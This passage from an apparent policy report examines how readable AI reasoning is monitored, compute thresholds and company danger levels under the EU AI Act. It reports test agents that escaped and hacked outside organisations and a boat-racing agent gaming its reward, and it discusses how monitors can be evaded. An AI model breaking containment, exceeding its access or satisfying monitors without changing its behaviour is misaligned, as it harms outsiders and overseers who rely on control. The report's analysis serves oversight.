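| Detection | How often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial |
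| Uplift | How much the text helps, compared with watching actions alone | Full |

No company fully disclosed all five indicators. Davies and Bearman argue that disclosing the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported each indicator. That is a generous reading of their table, in which all but one of the industry's disclosures are partial. The companies also use different tests and definitions, so readers cannot rank the models by the published figures.

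The scores used for the selection partly reflect judgement, and another team might have picked different indicators. One of the original report's two authors assigned the scores, the other reviewed them, and about ten researchers commented on the highest-scoring candidates. The audit's finding of incomplete disclosure depends less on those choices, because gaps appeared under four of the five headings.

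Outside access is particularly important because a third party needs the raw text to check the other results. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since competitors could use the text to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore propose access only for qualified evaluators. Several developers have already given METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Details of the architecture may be harder to obtain. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share them when they are highly relevant to an assessment of risk, but warned that they could easily leak.

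Greenblatt and colleagues have proposed that companies also report "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and that an outside evaluator verify the figure. This would turn Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 into a number that others could track. It would still be a proxy, since OpenAI's study suggests that better pretraining lets a model do more within the same depth.

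### Alternatives to reading the text

Some methods read activations directly. A probe is a small program that researchers train to detect a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to appear when a model is being deceptive. Probes take little compute because the model has already calculated the activations, and they do not need a chain of thought. However, they detect only the patterns they were trained to find. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and then human responders.

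A natural language autoencoder aims to translate activations into sentences. One model writes a description of another model's activations, and a third model tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations. In principle, the descriptions could give people something to read even when the original model writes nothing. But a description can allow accurate reconstruction and still mislead people, because the models that write and decode it may come to use words in unusual ways. Researchers therefore have to test whether the descriptions predict what the original model does.

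Developers could also train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method does not use a monitor's verdict as the reward. Doing so might teach the model to satisfy the monitor without changing its behaviour. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. These were experimental models, so the method may not work as well on a model like Astra. A chain of thought that predicts the output may also omit reasoning that a monitor needs.

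Asking a model about its work afterwards can produce more text to read. In its December 2025 evaluations, OpenAI asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the reply. Detection improved, and the reasoning was more informative than the answers. The method adds work only when someone wants a closer look, but it still depends on readable text.

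A developer can isolate a model without understanding its reasoning, by running it without internet access, limiting the files it can open and requiring approval for risky actions. Isolation protects people even if every monitor fails. It also makes an agent less useful, since customers want agents that can browse, send messages and operate software. The barriers must also be strong enough to contain the model. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without human guidance.

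These methods fail for different reasons, so combining them is safer than relying on one. None yet fully replaces a readable chain of thought. Probes may show that something is wrong without showing what, and isolating a model cannot show developers that it has acquired a dangerous goal.

### Whether the norm influenced Astra's design

The July 2025 request came too late to influence the use of transformers or reasoning in text, both of which developers had already adopted for performance. But it came early in the choice between having models reason in text and having them reason in activations. Researchers had already built small models with recurrent depth, but no company was known to have released a leading model that used it.

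If Astra does use recurrent depth, the best evidence that the norm influenced its design is Pachocki's reply. He defended the model by pointing to its limited depth, which suggests that OpenAI considered depth a safety concern. OpenAI may have looped the model fewer times than it otherwise would have. Or it may have stopped at that depth because further loops required too much computing or brought little improvement. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without records of the designs it rejected.

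The norm's effect on disclosure is clearer. OpenAI had developed tests and promised to publish the results before it had bad news to report. When the results were poor, it published them. After that promise, people would have noticed if it had stayed silent. The disclosure drew public criticism, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who called for an assessment of the risks.

None of this stopped the release. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI might reply that it did what the 2025 paper asked of companies, which was to weigh monitorability against other considerations. The paper set no minimum level of monitorability, so even its signatories could disagree about whether Astra complied. Like the US purchasing rule for OSI, the norm was a preference with no penalty for ignoring it.

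A legal requirement for readable reasoning would have more force, but it could keep a tool in use as it becomes less useful. Developers might comply by having models produce readable text while more of the actual computation moved into activations, so monitors would learn less from the text. A rule could also discourage companies from investing in probes or other methods that might work better. Korbak and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2025, warning that firm commitments to protect chains of thought in their current form might rule out more effective safety measures.

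The opposite danger is that companies will abandon readable reasoning before they have a reliable replacement. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two Google DeepMind researchers who also signed the 2025 paper, have proposed that any company moving away from chains of thought should have to show that monitorability has not declined. Astra would have failed a version of this test that counted only chains of thought, according to OpenAI's own figures.

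A broader version could let developers meet the standard with any combination of text, activations and actions, provided that monitors still caught harmful behaviour as often as before. This would be closer to a performance standard than a ban on looping would be, but it would depend on tests that stay realistic as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

The existing norm is easy to revise because it is voluntary and companies can change the architecture when they train a new model, but that may not last. If recurrent depth proves much cheaper, developers will write software and design data centres to suit it, and customers will expect the lower prices. Returning to more readable reasoning would then cost far more than the monitorability tax that OpenAI measured in 2025.

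## AI laws and company safety rules written before the models they cover

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the voluntary request to preserve readable reasoning. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also based extra duties for developers on how much computing they use to train a model. Several companies have published danger levels, which describe model abilities that would oblige them to add safeguards or stop work. The main features of these rules date from 2023 or earlier, and the models that tested them arrived in the summer of 2026.

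In this case, the architecture is the design of general-purpose AI models, including how much of a model's ability comes from training and how much from reasoning while it works on a task.

### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposed most of its duties on systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. This suited products with a single purpose. A general-purpose language model can draft a poem or screen a job applicant, so its developer could have argued that the duties fell on whoever chose how to use it.

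EU member states had begun drafting provisions on general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its release made the subject urgent. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the main terms that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties under the final AI Act. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

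The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, and the European Commission fits them into the existing ones. Under its guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it counts as a systemic risk.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but other parts of the Act have been delayed. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that some organisations using high-risk systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the Act first provided.

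### The agents that escaped during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitor was not running, so it did not catch the incident. Anthropic reported that one of its models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

Most of the Act's duties apply only once a developer makes a model available on the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. If the exclusion covers these incidents, a developer could have more duties for a chatbot already on sale than for a more dangerous model it has not yet released.

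*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit fits these incidents badly. The Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world, but not as part of a planned trial.

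People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the companies may also have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts doubt that the Act covers internal research. The Commission's case would be stronger if a model involved was already on sale in Europe, because its developer would then have had duties under the Act for that model.

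Company policies have similar limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with the EU and Californian rules, applies to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

The same boundary can also cover people the Act was meant to exempt. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics may be liable for models and code they publish alongside their papers. A university team could therefore face duties for a harmless model it posts online, while a company has none for a powerful one it tests in private. Market release was a reasonable proxy for public exposure when a model could harm outsiders only after somebody supplied it to them, but it is a poor one for an agent that can reach outsiders by itself.

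### What the Commission has done

On 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to investigate these developers, order changes and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how officials obtain access to a model, appoint independent experts and run a case that may end in a fine.

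OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The European Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the central uncertainty is whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

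On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers. Its *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the subjects as loss of control, monitorability and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

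On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it allows heavy fines and even bans. Those penalties help with an escaped test agent only if the Act covers the test.

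Staffing is another constraint. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more employees, subject to the 2027 budget.

### What the code of practice requires developers to report

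The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework explaining how it will identify and reduce severe risks. It also writes a report on each model, describing the model, the tests and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time:

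| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The code applies these reporting duties across a model's whole life, which arguably includes testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes, so the companies may have promised more than the Commission can enforce.

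*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) compares the code with recent laws in California and New York, which require leading developers to publish their safety policies. Reports to a regulator can contain more detail because they do not expose trade secrets or security weaknesses to the public, but publication lets academics and campaigners check the material too.

Both approaches rely heavily on what companies choose to measure and disclose. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including claims about how much computing power they use and how their models perform in tests.

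### Working out a model's training compute

Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Engineers can estimate the number before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. To predict each token in its training text, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to improve the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

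The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 later that year. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. This architecture kept V3 below the threshold, but V3 matched or beat the larger Llama model, which was above it, on many tests.

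### Why the threshold is becoming less informative

When negotiators agreed on the EU threshold in December 2023, no leading developer had released a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model like V3 takes about 37 trillion operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as many. The threshold includes the computing used to train a model to reason, but not this extra computing after training, which can greatly improve the answer.

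Training has also become more efficient. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an earlier article by Winter and Bullock, cites a fall in the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A fixed threshold becomes too broad as cheaper hardware lets more developers cross it, including some whose models are no longer unusual. It also becomes too narrow, because better methods let other developers build powerful models without reaching it.

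A threshold based on money can become outdated even faster. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning system on its V3 model, whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so it understates the full cost of development, as would any rule that counted only the final run.

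### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter for finding the few models that deserve closer examination, not as a precise measure of danger. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Thresholds also spare small companies the expense of proving that their models are harmless. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* criticizes compute thresholds but says they are almost certainly necessary to make rules for the most capable models workable.

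Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

This defence is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses than for harmless ones it catches, whose developers have to do some unnecessary paperwork. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so officials must find the model some other way. A low threshold reduces that risk, but it requires more developers to report and gives a small regulator more reports to read.

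### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Danger levels avoid the problem of counting computation by describing what a model can do. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, before any of its models was close to the higher levels. For hacking, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks, without human help.
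- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ruled out further development of a model that remained at the Critical level after OpenAI had applied safeguards. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, and the framework required it to halt development until it had.

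The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. OpenAI called the framework a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also told the White House it would delay the release.

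On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. If a monitor flagged a serious breach, staff were now expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it checked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company needed a broader approach than its existing framework and promised to revise that framework.

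The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company judged that these refusals, together with monitoring and limits on access, reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

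The danger level clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed valuable work on suspicion, before confirming the model's abilities, and cited a definition it had already published. Without that definition, it might have argued about what counted as dangerous while training continued. The Hugging Face incident would probably have prompted some of the same measures even without the framework.

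The Critical level had two weaknesses. First, OpenAI decided whether its own safeguards were adequate. An internal group advises on this, but company leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. Second, the level gave no warning of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved as Critical. A model could cause a serious incident by defeating just one well-protected system, rather than many, while nobody was watching.

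### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published a similar policy in September 2023, with numbered safety levels that called for stronger protections as models became more dangerous. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. As with Astra, uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards, but Anthropic had prepared them in advance and released the model on the day it announced them.

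Anthropic has also loosened its policy as models improved. Shortly before that release, it narrowed the kinds of insider threat that its third-level security had to withstand. In February 2026 it weakened its commitment to pause training if safeguards fell behind, making it depend partly on the company's position relative to competitors. Each company can reasonably argue for such changes, since a pause by one developer may let a less careful one take the lead. But stronger competition weakens a promise that depends on competitors' behaviour.

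### Rules that stop serving their purpose

Winter and Bullock use the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem of a legal rule relying on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. They took the idea from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points instead of for winning. The agent drove in circles collecting bonuses, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

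The closest precedent for AI compute thresholds is American control of supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers improved, doubling it about once a year to reach 85,000 million in 2000. By then, buyers could link many unrestricted machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

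A rule can also fail because lawmakers wrongly predict which product will succeed. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required manufacturers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties. Congress expected digital tape to become the standard for home recording and excluded recordings stored on computer drives. Within six years, a court ruled that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player, which made the law largely irrelevant.

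Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011 by defining driverless cars so broadly that its law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass a narrower one.

Winter and Bullock recommend avoiding proxies where possible, stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and making it easy to update. Avoiding proxies has limits. A speed limit is only a proxy for safe driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. Winter and Bullock chose cases of failure and did not count the rules that worked, so their examples show how rules go wrong but not how often.

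An agency can update its rules quickly if it has the authority. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia altered two chips to stay within the limits and sold the new versions there. A year later the department extended the restrictions to those chips and waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Nvidia still had a year to sell chips that met the rule but weakened its purpose.

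### Building the capacity to regulate first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate AI now and delay most restrictions until it is clear which ones are needed. They argue that AI might soon change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody can predict its risks in detail, and that competent institutions take years to build.

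Their proposals include:

- confidential reports to government and published safety policies, followed by independent audits;
- protection for employees who report dangers, even if no law has been broken;
- well-funded public bodies that can test models and pay enough to recruit experts;
- stronger security standards to stop spies from stealing models;
- definitions that an agency can update without new legislation.

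Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have placed little burden on companies, requiring about five of them to send one email every few months. They think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. That conclusion depends on their estimate of the stakes and on whether governments can turn the money into useful expertise.

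One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies should supervise the officials, and that testing and information-gathering are hard to abuse. They take more seriously the risk that governments could misuse AI, so they do not propose wider emergency powers.

A stronger objection is that expert officials without binding rules to enforce will act too late. They can warn that a model is dangerous, but if they have no authority to stop it, they must wait for legislators. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model.

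The EU's experience supports both sides. It had binding duties before the July incidents, but five months later the Commission was still gathering information and had not opened formal proceedings. More staff might have shortened the delay, but they could not have removed the doubt about whether the Act covers testing, which comes from the text of the law. A government with many experts and no authority could have done even less.

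Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, as a partial solution. For example, legislators could require a pause in training once a model can attack well-protected systems without help. This would provide authority in advance without restricting anyone until then. But somebody has to define the event and test for it, so the rule could become misspecified like any other.

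### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force. Either might help with rules that become outdated quickly, though the evidence is mixed.

When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two became the legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Its expiry in June 2015 forced Congress to act, and the replacement law ended bulk collection. The deadline gave opponents an opportunity, but they also had new evidence from Edward Snowden, who had revealed the programme two years earlier. The provision expired again in 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

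A sunset clause could therefore remove an outdated compute threshold that nobody would otherwise bother to repeal, but it could also remove a useful safety rule because deadlocked legislators failed to renew it. That risk is serious if Congress passes few laws.

Reviews are safer but easier to ignore. Winter and Bullock report that American agencies often treat reviews as a formality, although many experts still recommend them and they often work well in other countries. Annual reviews of the NIH guidelines led to real changes, but in the direction the laboratories wanted. A review is less likely to tighten a rule against the wishes of the companies that must follow it.

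The AI Act requires several reviews, and the Commission can update many of its details but not its central definitions. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Act's focus on models instead of the companies that make them. When a developer modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with its own full set of duties. Only legislators can change the focus on models, just as only Parliament can change Britain's 14-day limit.

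### Effects on the design of models

The AI Act and the company frameworks came after developers had settled on large transformers but before they released reasoning models and highly capable agents. The frameworks' danger levels came furthest ahead of what they governed, since OpenAI defined "Critical" hacking ability more than two and a half years before it had a model with that ability.

There is little evidence that any of these rules changed the architecture of AI models. The EU threshold gives developers a reason to prefer designs that need less training and do more reasoning afterwards, but those designs also perform well and save money. DeepSeek had strong commercial reasons to use only part of its model for each token. OpenAI's Critical level delayed Astra and changed the conditions under which staff trained and tested it. The rules for that level did not require OpenAI to keep the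 model's reasoning easy to monitor, and it became harder to monitor.

The chip export controls had a clearer effect on design. Nvidia made altered chips for the Chinese market only because of the American limits, and those chips made the limits less effective.

Company frameworks are the easiest of these rules to correct, but the companies that must follow them also decide when to change them. The Commission can revise the EU's compute threshold, but closing the gap for internal testing may require a new law. Legislators amended the Act when companies wanted relief, postponing some of the duties for high-risk uses, but they have not yet amended it to cover a danger that its drafters missed.
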